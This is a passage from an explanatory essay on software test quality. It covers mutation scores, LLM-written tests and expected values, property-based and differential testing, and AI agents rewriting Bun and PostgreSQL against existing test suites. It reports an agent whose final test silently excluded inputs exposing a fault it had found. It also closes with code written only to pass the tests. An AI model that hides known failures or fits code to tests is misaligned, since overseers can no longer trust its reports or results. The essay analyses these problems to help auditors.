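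This helps explain why a mutation score is a poor measure of a test suite's quality. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) studied real faults in nine C and Java programs and found that fewer than 1 percent of the mutants behaved like the real faults. If 100 out of 10,000 mutants resemble real faults, a suite that misses exactly those 100 still scores 99 percent. Among suites with the same number of tests, the score correlated only weakly with the detection of real faults. Chen and colleagues' objection to comparing only suites of equal size applies here too. But Papadakis and colleagues also found, independently of the correlation, that the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

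An auditor should therefore not read much into the difference between scores of 85 and 90 percent. The list of changes that the tests failed to catch is more valuable. If the tests still pass after a tool deletes the line that rejects an expired password, the auditor has found a gap in the tests, whatever the overall score.

### Mutants for a chosen kind of fault

An auditor who cares mainly about one danger, such as leaked personal data, may learn little from mutants that swap plus and minus signs. Meta's tool ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) makes mutants for a particular concern, and Foster and colleagues used it for privacy. They gave a language model a description of the concern, an earlier privacy fault and a class of the program, and prompted it to write a similar fault into the class. ACH kept the mutant if it compiled and passed the existing tests, because passing meant that those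 tests did not detect it. The researchers then prompted the model to judge whether the mutant was equivalent to the original. If the answer was no, they prompted it for a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, but a quarter of these were identical to the original code. In a sample of 381 that people checked by hand, 93 differed from the original only in a comment, which might describe a bug that the code didn't contain. The model alone recognized only 47 percent of the equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code. This rose to 96 percent when Foster and colleagues first removed the added comments and identical copies.

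ACH produced 571 new tests. Of these, 277 added no line coverage, so a team guided by coverage alone would have discarded them, even though each detected a fault that no existing test could. Engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they reviewed but judged only 36 percent relevant to privacy.

These tests all pass on the current code, because ACH discards any that fail. They can detect such a fault if a later change introduces it, but not if it is already in the code.

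Becker and colleagues adapted the method to look for faults in new changes. When a programmer proposes a change, a language model lists ways it could go wrong, creates a mutant of the old version for each one, and writes tests that pass on the old version but fail on the mutant. Meta then runs those tests on the proposed version. A failure shows that the behavior has changed, but the programmer may have intended that change, so the oracle problem arises again.

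Using this method and a simpler one, Becker and colleagues asked 41 engineers whether they had intended a change in behavior. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures. The other 33 messages took the engineers only a few minutes each. That made the work worthwhile for Meta, but a person who knew the purpose of the change still had to decide which test failures were faults.

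### When a test triggers a fault and passes anyway

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much incorrect expected values matter when language models write both the program and its tests, in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026). They asked five models to solve small Python programming tasks, sometimes with deliberately vague instructions, and compared the results with reference solutions. Of 233,300 programs, 73,785 were faulty. They dropped the faults that at least a quarter of their tests could trigger and kept only the hardest fault for each model and task, which left 6,066.

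For each faulty program, they had a model write tests and then built suites by picking tests at random, keeping each one that raised statement coverage, branch coverage or the mutation score. They stopped when the suite scored as high as all the generated tests together. Their definitions separate triggering from detection. For a test t:

```
triggered:  faulty(t) ≠ correct(t)
detected:   faulty(t) ≠ correct(t)  and  faulty(t) ≠ expected(t)
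```

Here `faulty(t)` and `correct(t)` are the outputs of the faulty program and the reference solution, and `expected(t)` is the answer written in the test.

| Suites built for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

About a third of the faults produced a wrong output during testing, but nearly all the tests in which this happened still passed. Overall, the mutation score did no better than statement coverage at triggering the faults. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that language models make different mistakes from people, and that the usual mutants don't resemble the models' mistakes. A model that misinterprets a task may write a clean solution to the wrong problem, and changing a symbol in that solution won't reveal the misinterpretation.

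The low detection rate follows from the definitions. If a test takes its expected answer from the faulty program, then `expected(t)` equals `faulty(t)` and the test cannot detect the fault with any input. This happened with the text-comparison bug in Zhao and colleagues' study. Such a test can still look useful. If a tool records FFmpeg's wrong answer for (65535, 65535) as the expected value, the test detects four of the seven mutants in the table above.

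A language model that writes tests by reading the code tends to use the value the code returns as the expected result, even when that value is wrong. If the model does write the correct value, the test fails on the faulty program, and a tool that keeps only passing tests discards it, even though it would have revealed the fault.

Hamidi and colleagues tried to correct this by hiding the code. They gave the models the task description and inputs already known to trigger the fault, and asked for the expected values. This raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average for the suites built on the mutation score, and from 1 to 28.6 percent in the best case. They report no improvement for the coverage-based suites, because new expected values don't change what a test executes. That explanation is hard to follow, since those suites triggered at least as many faults as the mutation-based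 ones, and correct expected values should have exposed some of them.

The study's exact figures should not be applied to a million-line program, because it covered short functions, used mostly small models and selected faults that were hard to trigger. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on program size. An auditor should ask where the expected values came from and whether anyone discarded failing tests. For the riskiest functions, someone who hasn't seen the code can work out a few answers from the requirements and compare them with those in the tests. If that takes too much work, a tester can instead state a rule that every output must satisfy.

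## Testing general properties on generated inputs

A tester can often state a rule that every correct output must satisfy without working out any particular output. For example, a sorted list has to be in order, and a file should be unchanged after it is compressed and unpacked. Property-based testing checks such a rule, called a property, on many generated inputs. An auditor then has one rule to judge instead of hundreds of expected values, but also has to find out which inputs the tool generated.

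### How a tool looks for a counterexample

Many programmers know the method from QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell that Claessen and Hughes presented in *QuickCheck* (2000). One of their examples tests a function that reverses lists:

1. The tester states the property. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order: `reverse(xs + ys) == reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)`.
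2. A generator draws random lists for `xs` and `ys`. QuickCheck starts with small ones and gradually makes them larger.
3. The tool checks the property on each pair. It stops at the first failure and prints the two lists as a counterexample, or reports success after 100 passes.
4. Newer tools then shrink the counterexample. They try simpler versions of the failing input and keep those that still fail. Glock, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Teralizer*, give the example of a failing input of 776,837 that shrinks to 1.

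Claessen and Hughes also give an example in which the tester writes the right-hand side of the property in the wrong order. QuickCheck printed the counterexample [2] and [−2, 1] on the first test. A failure shows only that the function and the property disagree, and in this case the mistake was in the property, not the function.

Many properties apply only to some inputs. For example, the rule that inserting a number leaves a list ordered applies only to lists that were already ordered. QuickCheck discards unsuitable lists and draws new ones, up to 1,000 in total. In one run, this produced only 64 usable tests. In another, all 100 tests passed, but 49 inserted a number into an empty list and 32 into a list with one element. Only 19 used a longer list, where most mistakes would show.

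This happens because short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance. Every list with one element is ordered, but only about one in 3.6 million random arrangements of ten different numbers is. Claessen and Hughes recommend a custom generator that builds ordered lists directly. They also added a command that prints how often each kind of input occurred. An auditor should ask to see these counts, because "100 tests passed" doesn't show how many of the tests used very short lists.

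### Fuzzing, differential testing and metamorphic testing

Several other methods run a program on generated inputs but use different oracles. Fuzzing usually checks for crashes. Differential testing compares the program's output with that of another program, or with the same program's output when it calculates the answer another way. Metamorphic testing runs one program on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs relate as expected. These methods overlap with property-based testing, because a property can also compare two programs or two runs.

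The parcel function from the coverage examples charged minus 7 euros for a light ordinary parcel with a coupon. If each method generates that parcel, this is what it would notice:

| Method | Possible check | Does it detect the −7 euros? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | The program doesn't crash | No |
| Property of one output | The price is never negative | Yes |
| Differential testing | The website and the app charge the same | Only if one of them gets it right |
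| Metamorphic testing | A coupon never raises the price | No |

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes real cases of both kinds of comparison. The database ArangoDB has a function that replaces one piece of text with another. A differential test against the equivalent Python function showed that ArangoDB returned "null" for an empty text, where Python returned an empty text. The developers merged a fix the next day. The manual for cronie, which starts jobs at set times, gives two ways to write "every Sunday at midnight". A metamorphic test can check that both produce the same schedule, even if the tester has no list of the right times.

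### An empty position belongs to no slice

FFmpeg's faulty function compares the table entry for a neighboring block with the number of the current slice. A tester who knew nothing about the fault could still have written this property:

```
for any slice number s:
    table[left] = 65535        # marks the position as empty
    same_slice(table, left, s) must return false
```

The rule follows from the purpose of the table and not from the comparison in the code, so it is true even where the code is wrong. The function breaks it for exactly one slice number, 65535. Whether the test finds that number depends on the generator:

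| How the generator picks the slice number | Chance of failure per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of exposing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic values, from 0 to 20 | 0 | No number is enough |
| Uniformly from 0 to 65535 | 1 in 65,536 | About 196,000 |
| Uniformly from all 32-bit integers | 1 in 4.3 billion | About 12.9 billion |
| Boundary values first: 0, 1, 65534, 65535 | Certain by the fourth draw | At most 4 |

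QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default, so with uniform draws from 0 to 65535 it has about a 1 in 655 chance of finding the fault. At a million calls a second, 196,000 draws would take a fifth of a second, and trying all 65,536 values would take even less time.

Many tools add boundary values automatically. Glock and colleagues mention that jqwik, a tool for Java, tries 0, 1 and the largest 32-bit integer. FFmpeg's slice counter is a 32-bit integer, so a tool that chooses boundary values by type would try 2,147,483,647 and miss 65535. The tester would have to specify that the table holds only 16-bit numbers, and might well notice the problem while doing so, without running a test.

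Since the repair, the property needs to hold only for numbers up to 65534, so the generator should stop there. If the comparison itself is unchanged, the test still fails at 65535, but this is a false alarm because no video can cause the function to receive that number any more.

The fault would have been easy to find for someone testing this one function. But FFmpeg contains a great many functions, and somebody would have had to choose this one and write down what it was meant to do.

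### Wrong answers from SQLite and C compilers

SQLite is a database engine, a program that stores tables and answers queries written in the language SQL. It is much smaller than a million-line program, but few programs of any size have been tested as much. In 2023, its developers counted about 156,000 lines of code in the program and 92 million lines of test code and scripts, 590 times as many. One of their four main collections of tests reaches 100 percent branch coverage and MC/DC for the core of the program. Before a release, the developers run a longer version of this collection, with about 248.5 million tests. The tests also simulate failures. For example, they make the program's first request for memory fail, then the second, and so on until an operation finishes without reaching the failure.

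The other collections include a differential test, which sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four other database engines and compares the answers. A fuzzer that alters both the query and the database file runs at least 500 million cases a day.

SQLite's developers added much of their fuzzing after high coverage had proved insufficient. Their testing had long concentrated on full MC/DC when a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop appeared in 2014, yet for a while fuzzers found many problems. Most were assertions that failed in obscure circumstances, but there were also crashes and a few wrong results. The developers see a conflict between the two methods. MC/DC discourages checks for situations that should never occur, because no test can reach them, but those checks protect a program from hostile input.

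Fuzzers seldom notice when a database returns a plausible but wrong answer. The researcher Manuel Rigger found many such cases in SQLite. His tool SQLancer generates tables and queries and checks them with metamorphic oracles. One of these oracles relies on the fact that a condition in SQL can be true, false or unknown. Take a table of three parcels:

| Parcel | Weight | Is "weight over 20 kg" true? |
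|---|---|---|
| A | 10 kg | False |
| B | 25 kg | True |
| C | Not recorded | Unknown |

A database query for all parcels returns A, B and C. Separate queries for the parcels where the condition "is heavy" is true, false and unknown must together return each of those parcels exactly once. If one is missing or appears twice, the engine has made a mistake, and the tester can detect it without working out the right answer to any query. If the engine consistently confused A and B, treating the light parcel as heavy and the heavy one as light, the check would miss the error because the three queries would still return each parcel once.

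SQLite's developers say that most of the bugs Rigger found are obscure cases involving conversion between data types, and that many were in features not yet released, but they still consider them real. Since the tests execute every branch of the core, at least some of these wrong answers presumably came from code with full branch coverage.

Testers have used a similar method on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Csmith generates random C programs, each of which prints a number calculated from its variables. The tester compiles the same program with several compilers and runs each compiled version. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler translated the program incorrectly.

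This works only if the C program has a definite meaning. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and a compiler may then do anything, so a difference in output would not be evidence of a bug. Csmith therefore generates programs that avoid undefined operations. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it for three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

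### What property tests add to an existing suite

Those results come from researchers who spent years on a generator for one kind of program. Studies of everyday property tests report more modest results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) measured how many mutants such tests detect in 40 projects. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) gives the totals. Ordinary unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that any test detected, and property tests found 467. The property tests must therefore have found about 245 that the unit tests missed. There were far fewer property tests, and each was about 50 times as effective as a unit test.

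Simple properties were the most effective. Tests that looked for exceptions, checked whether a collection contained an item or checked the type of a result were over 19 times better at finding mutants than other property tests. Of all detections, 76 percent came within 20 generated inputs and 96 percent within 350. This suggests that running the same tests for longer adds little, but only for faults as easy to trigger as a typical mutant. For example, 350 uniformly drawn inputs would almost certainly miss FFmpeg's fault.

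Canedo's own study, of an air traffic control simulator that already had 3,819 hand-written tests, found a much smaller benefit. In four parts of the program, with 366 mutants, the property tests detected only 3 that the hand-written tests had missed, while the hand-written tests detected 64 that the property tests had missed. The property tests were still 6 to 33 times as efficient per test, though Canedo treats this as a rough figure because the count of hand-written tests includes many that run the code only incidentally. The study covers one system, and the same person was responsible for both kinds of test. Its most useful part is the explanation of why the property tests found so little.

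### Properties that copy the program

An aircraft waiting to land flies a racetrack-shaped loop whose width is twice its turn radius. One of Canedo's property tests checks that the simulated loop is within 6 percent of the correct width. A mutant lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrinks the loop to 76 percent of its correct width. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function and the aircraft's actual speed, so the expected width shrank too.

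When Canedo instead took the speed from the published American procedure for such loops, the tests detected 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. When he did the reverse in another part, rewriting a good property to take its expected value from the code, the tests no longer detected 4 of 19 mutants.

Some tools deliberately derive all their properties from the code. Teralizer, built by Glock and colleagues, follows an existing test's path through the program and produces a more general rule. For example, it can turn a test that the absolute value of 0 is 0 into the rule that the absolute value of x is x for every x from 0 upward. Like other tests derived from the code, such a rule can reveal only later changes. In mature test suites written by developers, Teralizer raised mutation scores by only 0.05 to 0.07 percentage points.

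Bauer, Glock and Pinzger (2026), in *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics*, derive properties without starting from a test. They obtained usable properties for 82 percent of the methods in a collection of numerical programs, but for 2.8 percent of those in 11 real projects, where methods work with complicated objects instead of numbers.

Documentation is a more independent source of properties. Mo, Ulfat and colleagues (2026), in *PROGRESS*, had a language model write properties for methods from 25 Java systems, using the documentation as well as the code. The properties detected 328 of 562 mutants, or 58 percent. A tool that recorded the mutants' own outputs as the expected values inevitably detected none. The properties did worst on boundary problems, like the fault in FFmpeg, detecting 16 of 80 mutants that shifted a boundary, such as by replacing `>=`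 with `>`.

The 58 percent detection rate is probably higher than an audit would achieve. Mo and colleagues seem to have generated one set of properties per method, so the model would have read the correct code rather than the mutants. An auditor's model may have only the faulty version. In a variant where the model saw only the method's first line (its name, inputs and type of result) and the documentation, the properties detected 224 mutants, or 40 percent. Mo and colleagues also discarded the 7 percent of properties that failed on the original program because they assumed the program was correct, whereas an auditor would investigate those failures.

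### Inputs that a generator rarely makes

A property is useless if the generator never produces an input it applies to. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the generator as arguably the most important part of property-based testing. One method is to generate random inputs and discard the invalid ones. This works for simple search trees, which programs use to store sorted data, but less well for red-black trees, which must also obey rules about balance. *Etna* calls the method hopeless for generating C programs without undefined operations.

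A random generator can also fail to meet quite ordinary conditions. One of Mo and colleagues' properties concerned cookies, the small records that websites store in a browser, and required each record to have a field called "name". The generator chose field names at random and produced no valid cookie in 1,000 attempts, so the tool never checked the property.

One remedy is to score each input by how many of the property's conditions it meets, then keep the highest-scoring inputs and alter them further. In a sample of 150 properties with conditions that are hard to meet, this search satisfied all the conditions for 70 and failed for the other 80, while plain random generation succeeded for only 18. Such a search would also need a suitable condition to aim for. It could gradually reach an input with 65,536 slices if somebody scored inputs higher for each additional slice, but nobody had a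 reason to do that before the fault was known.

### AI agents that propose properties

Developers have been slow to adopt property-based testing, largely because inventing rules and generators is hard. Language models can now do both. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, that reads a Python module and proposes properties that it finds evidence for in the documentation or code. It then writes and runs the tests and decides whether each failure is a bug or a false alarm. As Naziri and colleagues summarize the results, the agent reported 984 likely bugs in 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 from the four-fifths that a model ranked highest and judged 28 of them real.

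Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent on ten large programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH, PyTorch and the compilers GCC and Clang. They used the model Claude Opus 5, and for most of these programs they supplied only a short piece of code that runs the program and returns its output. Writing the tests cost about $2.20 per feature. They sent 180 bug reports to the developers of the ten programs, with this outcome:

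| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed and new | 65 |
| Confirmed, but others had already reported the bug | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Still waiting for an answer | 68 |

Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or unexpected exceptions. The others were wrong results, which ordinary fuzzing would have missed. In cronie, for instance, a job set for every second day of the week starting on Sunday should not run on Mondays, but the program listed midnight on Monday among the upcoming runs. The agent found this by writing a 92-line model of the manual and comparing its schedule with cronie's.

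Few reports were rejected, because the failures had been heavily filtered. A model sorted them first, and the researchers then read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. Of the 30 unsorted failures they examined from a related run, only 9 were real bugs. Most raw failures from such an agent are therefore likely to be false alarms.

The agent can also write a final test that misses a fault it has already found. In one session, it reported that a PyTorch function failed in a particular kind of call, but its final test no longer generated such calls. An auditor who sees only the finished tests would not know about the failure, and should ask for the agent's reports and a list of the inputs it excluded.

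Agents have not replaced specialized fuzzers. In 12 hours, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while an agent's tests found 4, with no overlap between the two sets. The agent's tests were not designed to find crashes, and they covered only 30 features of each compiler.

### Rules for very large systems

Of the agent's tests, 78 percent checked a property stated in documentation, and each test covered one feature, such as a single database function. For a large program, this approach produces thousands of small rules. GCC's manual alone yielded 1,000 features to test, and the documentation of vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users at once, yielded 4,399. A program could pass tests of all these rules and still fail when its features are used together, and the manual may not describe how they should interact.

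Rules for a whole system tend to be weak, so incorrect behavior can satisfy them. Canedo's simulator once sent an aircraft around a perfectly shaped loop 8.5 nautical miles from the point it was supposed to circle. The property tests for such loops passed because they checked the order in which the aircraft flew the loop's parts but not its position. A sorting program that always returned an empty list would likewise satisfy the rule that its output must be in order.

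A language model can answer a question in many acceptable ways, so Naziri and colleagues test vLLM by comparing its runs with each other rather than with a single correct answer. One property they test is that an answer should not depend on which other requests vLLM is handling at the same time. This check can reveal a fault in how vLLM combines requests, but it does not show whether the answer is good.

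In other cases the rule is clear, but the program's output doesn't show whether the program followed it. The cronie manual says which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it has read a given line. The agent's test uses the fact that cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings. It writes 1,000 settings to a file and then adds the line in question. If cronie reports an error, it has read the line as a setting.

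## Accepting a very large program because its tests pass

A million-line program can pass tests of every function and feature individually and still fail when its parts work together. In 2026, developers began using AI agents to rewrite programs of this size in days or weeks, and they relied heavily on existing test suites to decide whether to accept the new code. The faults they found afterwards give some idea of how much passing a test suite shows about a program this large.

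### What tests of single parts miss

Codex CLI is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Wang and Sengupta (2026, *From Translation to Superset*) used a language model to translate it from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, with 2,621 unit tests. The Python version sent requests to OpenAI's server in a form the server rejected, so it always fell back on another interface. The unit tests did not reveal this. Wang and Sengupta noticed it only when they ran the whole agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 practical tasks, and it solved 31 percent of them, while the original solved almost half.

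Another fault was in the installation rather than the translated code. Installing the Python version changed the Python packages on the test machine, which broke tasks that needed the old ones. After Wang and Sengupta isolated the installation and added a missing search tool, the score rose from 35 to 45 percent.

A program with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs. Most pairs never interact, but the ones that do are hard to list because components can affect each other through shared files, memory or installed packages as well as through direct calls.

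Configuration options multiply the work further. Like the number of paths through a program, the number of possible builds doubles with each on/off option, so 30 options give about 1.07 billion. At ten minutes per build, one computer would need roughly 20,000 years to test them all. Testers can instead make sure that they try every combination of any two options, which takes only eight builds:

1. Turn all 30 options off in the first build.
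2. Turn each option on in exactly four of the other seven builds, and give each option a different set of four. There are 35 such sets, so 30 options fit.

Any two options are both off in the first build. Each option is on in four of the other seven builds, so any two are both on in at least one. No two options are on in the same four builds, so each is also on at least once while the other is off. The tests can still miss a fault that needs three particular settings at once.

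Concurrency, or running several operations at the same time, also makes the number of possible cases grow very quickly. Two database transactions of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three can do so in about 5.6 trillion. A test usually tries only the order that happens to occur. Suppose a hospital's database must always show at least one doctor on call, and two doctors sign off at the same moment. Each transaction reads that the other doctor is still on call, so both succeed and the database shows no doctor on call.

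Databases offer a setting called serializable isolation, which promises that concurrent transactions will produce a result that could also have occurred if they had run one after another. Jepsen, which specializes in testing databases, tested this promise in PostgreSQL 12.3 on a single machine with the default configuration. Feng recounts in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* that Jepsen found a violation in 2020 and that PostgreSQL's developers fixed it within weeks. PostgreSQL was by then a mature database with a large regression suite.

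### Tests that pass or fail at random

Developers call a test flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the code. The cause may be a slow network, a timeout or the order in which operations finish. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that almost 16 percent of Google's tests showed some flakiness and that about 1.5 percent of all test runs gave a flaky result. Of the cases where a test went from passing to failing, 84 percent involved a flaky test.

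In a large suite, even very rare random failures can affect many runs. If each of 60,000 tests fails by chance once in 100,000 runs, about 45 percent of complete runs will contain at least one failure. Developers therefore often rerun failed tests and accept a later pass.

Rerunning failed tests saves time, but it can hide real faults. Suppose a test fails half the time because two operations sometimes finish in the wrong order. If the developers allow three attempts, the test will pass in seven out of eight cases. An auditor should ask for the results of the first attempts and a list of the tests that needed more than one attempt.

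### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, and bundles code. Its developers wrote it mainly in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory explicitly. Memory-management mistakes caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, so in May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of computation at list prices.

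Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the procedure. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, and the agents used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so his account also promotes his employer's product. It is nevertheless specific about what went wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at the same time:

1. They wrote a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and a list of how long each piece of data has to stay in memory.
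2. They translated the 1,448 Zig files one by one, keeping as close to the original as possible. Two agents reviewed each translation and another applied their corrections.
3. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They ran Bun's test suite and fixed the failures.

The suite could test both versions because its authors had written it in TypeScript, not Zig. At first, 972 test files failed on Bun's test servers. Two days later there were 23. Sumner merged the new code once the whole suite had passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each with two types of processor. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test. These are his figures for three of the six platforms:

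| Platform | Tests | Assertions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 60,624 | 1,386,826 |
| macOS | 58,850 | 1,259,953 |
| Windows | 57,337 | 1,007,544 |

"All tests pass" covers 27 percent fewer assertions on Windows than on Linux. A count of skipped and deleted tests doesn't include edited ones. One test required Bun to report an error when given a file with 25,000 nested tables. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file and failed the test. Changing the test is reasonable in such a case, but an auditor should compare the test files from before and after a rewrite and ask about every change.

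The port is close to a natural experiment. The developers replaced most of the program's text but kept the suite and the intended behavior, so faults that surfaced later show what the suite had missed. By July, they knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. They had fixed all of them. Sumner explains four:

| Old version | New version | What a test needed to show it |
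|---|---|---|
| Ignored a stray last byte in some text | Crashed | Text with an odd number of bytes |
| Had room for 8.4 million file names | Had room for 270,272 | A very large project |
| Printed the package name "oxfmt" | Printed "oxfmtr" | A check of the exact text on the screen |
| Updated a list used for reloading web pages | Skipped the update | A release build |

Like FFmpeg's fault with 65,536 slices, the limit on file names causes a failure only when the input is unusually large. An agent had used 64 as a temporary value where the old code had 2,048, and a comment in the code marked it as temporary. Someone could have found it by searching the code for unfinished work, without running a test.

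Nineteen regressions are few for half a million lines, but these are only the known ones, and users had only had two months to find them. The new version also fixed 128 bugs that the developers could reproduce in the last Zig version. For example, the old version leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time it bundled a certain project. After bundling it 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes and the new version used 609. Both versions would have passed a test that bundled the project once and checked the output. Not all 128 fixes came from the translation, since the developers also improved their tools for finding leaks.

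### When the tested build is not the shipped one

The fault with reloading web pages arose because developers usually compile a program in two ways. A debug build contains extra checks that help them find mistakes. The release build, which users get, leaves out many of these checks so that the program runs faster.

Bun's development server keeps a list of files that it has to reload when a programmer edits them. The function `insert_stale` adds a file to the list and returns its position. The old code called this function inside an assertion, which checked that the position was the expected one. In simplified form, the two versions were:

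```
Zig:   assert(insert_stale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates `insert_stale(file) == expected` before calling it, and this adds the file to the list. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks equivalent, but it is an instruction to the compiler, which removes the entire line from a release build, including the call to `insert_stale`.

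| Build | Does it add the file? |
|---|---|
| Zig, debug | Yes |
| Zig, release | Yes |
| Rust, debug | Yes |
| Rust, release | No |

In the Rust release build, reloading failed in some projects that use React, a library for building web pages. Every test of this feature could pass on the debug build, and a coverage report from that build would show the line as executed. Since the fault survived a complete pass, either the suite didn't test this case or it tested it only in a debug build. Moving the call out of the assertion solves the problem:

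```
position = insert_stale(file)
debug_assert!(position == expected)
```

An auditor should check that the tests ran on the same files that users download. Comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file, is enough to confirm this.

With access to the source code, someone who understands this fault can also search the whole program for other calls to `debug_assert!` and check whether any contain an operation that the program needs. This search covers every input, including those that no tester thought of.

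### Whether a suite that missed old bugs can support new code

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to this use of the suite. He asks, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" He argues that if a million lines of new code can ship because the tests catch everything, it is hard to explain why the Zig version had so many bugs.

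The usual reply is that the test suite has to support only the claim that the Rust version behaves as the Zig version did. That claim holds even if both versions leak memory in the same place. Equivalence is what matters to someone deciding whether to switch, since bugs that both versions share are no reason to keep the old one.

This answers part of the objection. The suite's failure to catch the old bugs doesn't refute the claim that the two versions are equivalent, but it weakens the support for it. A test that misses an old memory leak because it doesn't measure memory in that situation would also miss a new leak there. The 128 old bugs therefore mark places where the two versions could differ without failing a test, and the 19 regressions show that they did differ in some places.

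Kelley also calls the new code unreviewed, but Sumner's account contradicts this. Sumner says that two agents checked each translated file against the original and that he compared a lot of the code himself. He gives three examples of serious memory errors that the reviewing agents found in code that compiled successfully. The translation was also so literal that it left less room for differences from the original than a program written from scratch would have. The claim that the two programs are equivalent rests on this similarity as well as on the tests, so passing the test suite would be weaker evidence of equivalence for a rewrite that redesigned the program.

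Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team fuzzed Bun before the port. Sumner writes that it fuzzed Bun's interfaces around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him that it wasn't fuzzing anything. An auditor would need the fuzzer's logs to settle this. After the port, the developers began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and configuration files. The program had already passed its whole test suite, but about 100 billion fuzzer executions led to around 15 proposed fixes.

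### Different programs with the same perfect score

PostgreSQL is one of the most widely used databases, and its developers wrote it in C. In a project called pgrust, Michael Malis and Jason Seibel have been using AI agents to produce a version in Rust. They measured their progress with PostgreSQL's regression suite, which sends queries to the database and compares the answers with stored ones. malisper.me's *Postgres in Rust* describes four attempts:

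| Attempt | Method | Tests passed | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents added one feature at a time, later working through the failing test files | 96% | The internal design differed too much from PostgreSQL's |
| 2 | A tool called c2rust translated the C code automatically | 100% | 5.3 million lines that were very hard to change |
| 3 | Agents rewrote that code piece by piece | None reported | About 10,000 connections between the pieces didn't match |
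| 4 | The same, but agents checked the connections early | 100% | About eight times slower than PostgreSQL |

The first attempt passed 96 percent of its tests and looked nearly finished. The remaining tests mostly concerned the planner, the part that decides how to carry out a query, and passing them would have meant rebuilding much of the program. Malis abandoned it because he suspected similar differences in backups and other areas. A pass rate doesn't show how much work the remaining failures will take to fix, or whether they come from one deep problem or many small ones.

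The third attempt failed because pieces that could each look right by themselves didn't fit together. Agents had translated the same PostgreSQL data type as a reference in some pieces and as a plain number in others.

The second and fourth attempts both scored 100 percent on the test suite, although one was about as fast as PostgreSQL and the other was eight times slower. The suite wasn't designed to measure speed, so someone who saw only the scores could not have known about this difference.

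Feng examined the version with the perfect score, which passed 46,066 queries. He had Claude compare 18 of the test files with PostgreSQL's originals, and they matched exactly. All 230 entries in the official list of tests were there too, so the result appears genuine. But the conditions were easier than they sound:

- The public script ran the test files one after another, whereas PostgreSQL's own script runs groups of them with about 20 simultaneous connections.
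- It turned off the setting that makes sure data has reached the disk. This is normal for these tests, but it means that they do not show whether data survives a power failure.
- A separate suite for simultaneous transactions was not part of the default run.
- No server reran the tests automatically after each change, so the score might not apply to later versions.

pgrust's developers didn't treat its test score as sufficient. The announcement, *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* (malisper.me), also says that pgrust is not ready for production. In October 2026, *pgrust v0.4-beta* (Malis, 2026) still advised against using pgrust as the main database for data that people can't risk losing.

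The tests compare pgrust with PostgreSQL 18.3, which has faults of its own. In August 2026, PostgreSQL (2026) announced fixes for 28 security vulnerabilities and more than 110 other bugs across its supported versions and a test version. PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026) for November list several more bugs that could corrupt indexes, and warn users not to trust existing incremental backups. A perfect copy of version 18.3 would pass every test and still contain any of these faults that version 18.3 had.

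### Programs built to pass the tests

In all these projects, agents kept changing the code until the tests passed. This makes a pass weaker evidence than it would be for a program whose authors had never seen the tests. The parcel function, which should charge 5 euros plus 10 for a weight over 20 kg or express delivery, shows the most extreme case. The four test parcels that gave it full coverage and a perfect mutation score were 10 kg, 20 kg and 25 kg ordinary, and 10 kg express. This program also passes all four tests:

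```
price(weight, express):
    if weight == 10 and not express:
        return 5
    if weight == 20 and not express:
        return 5
    return 15
```

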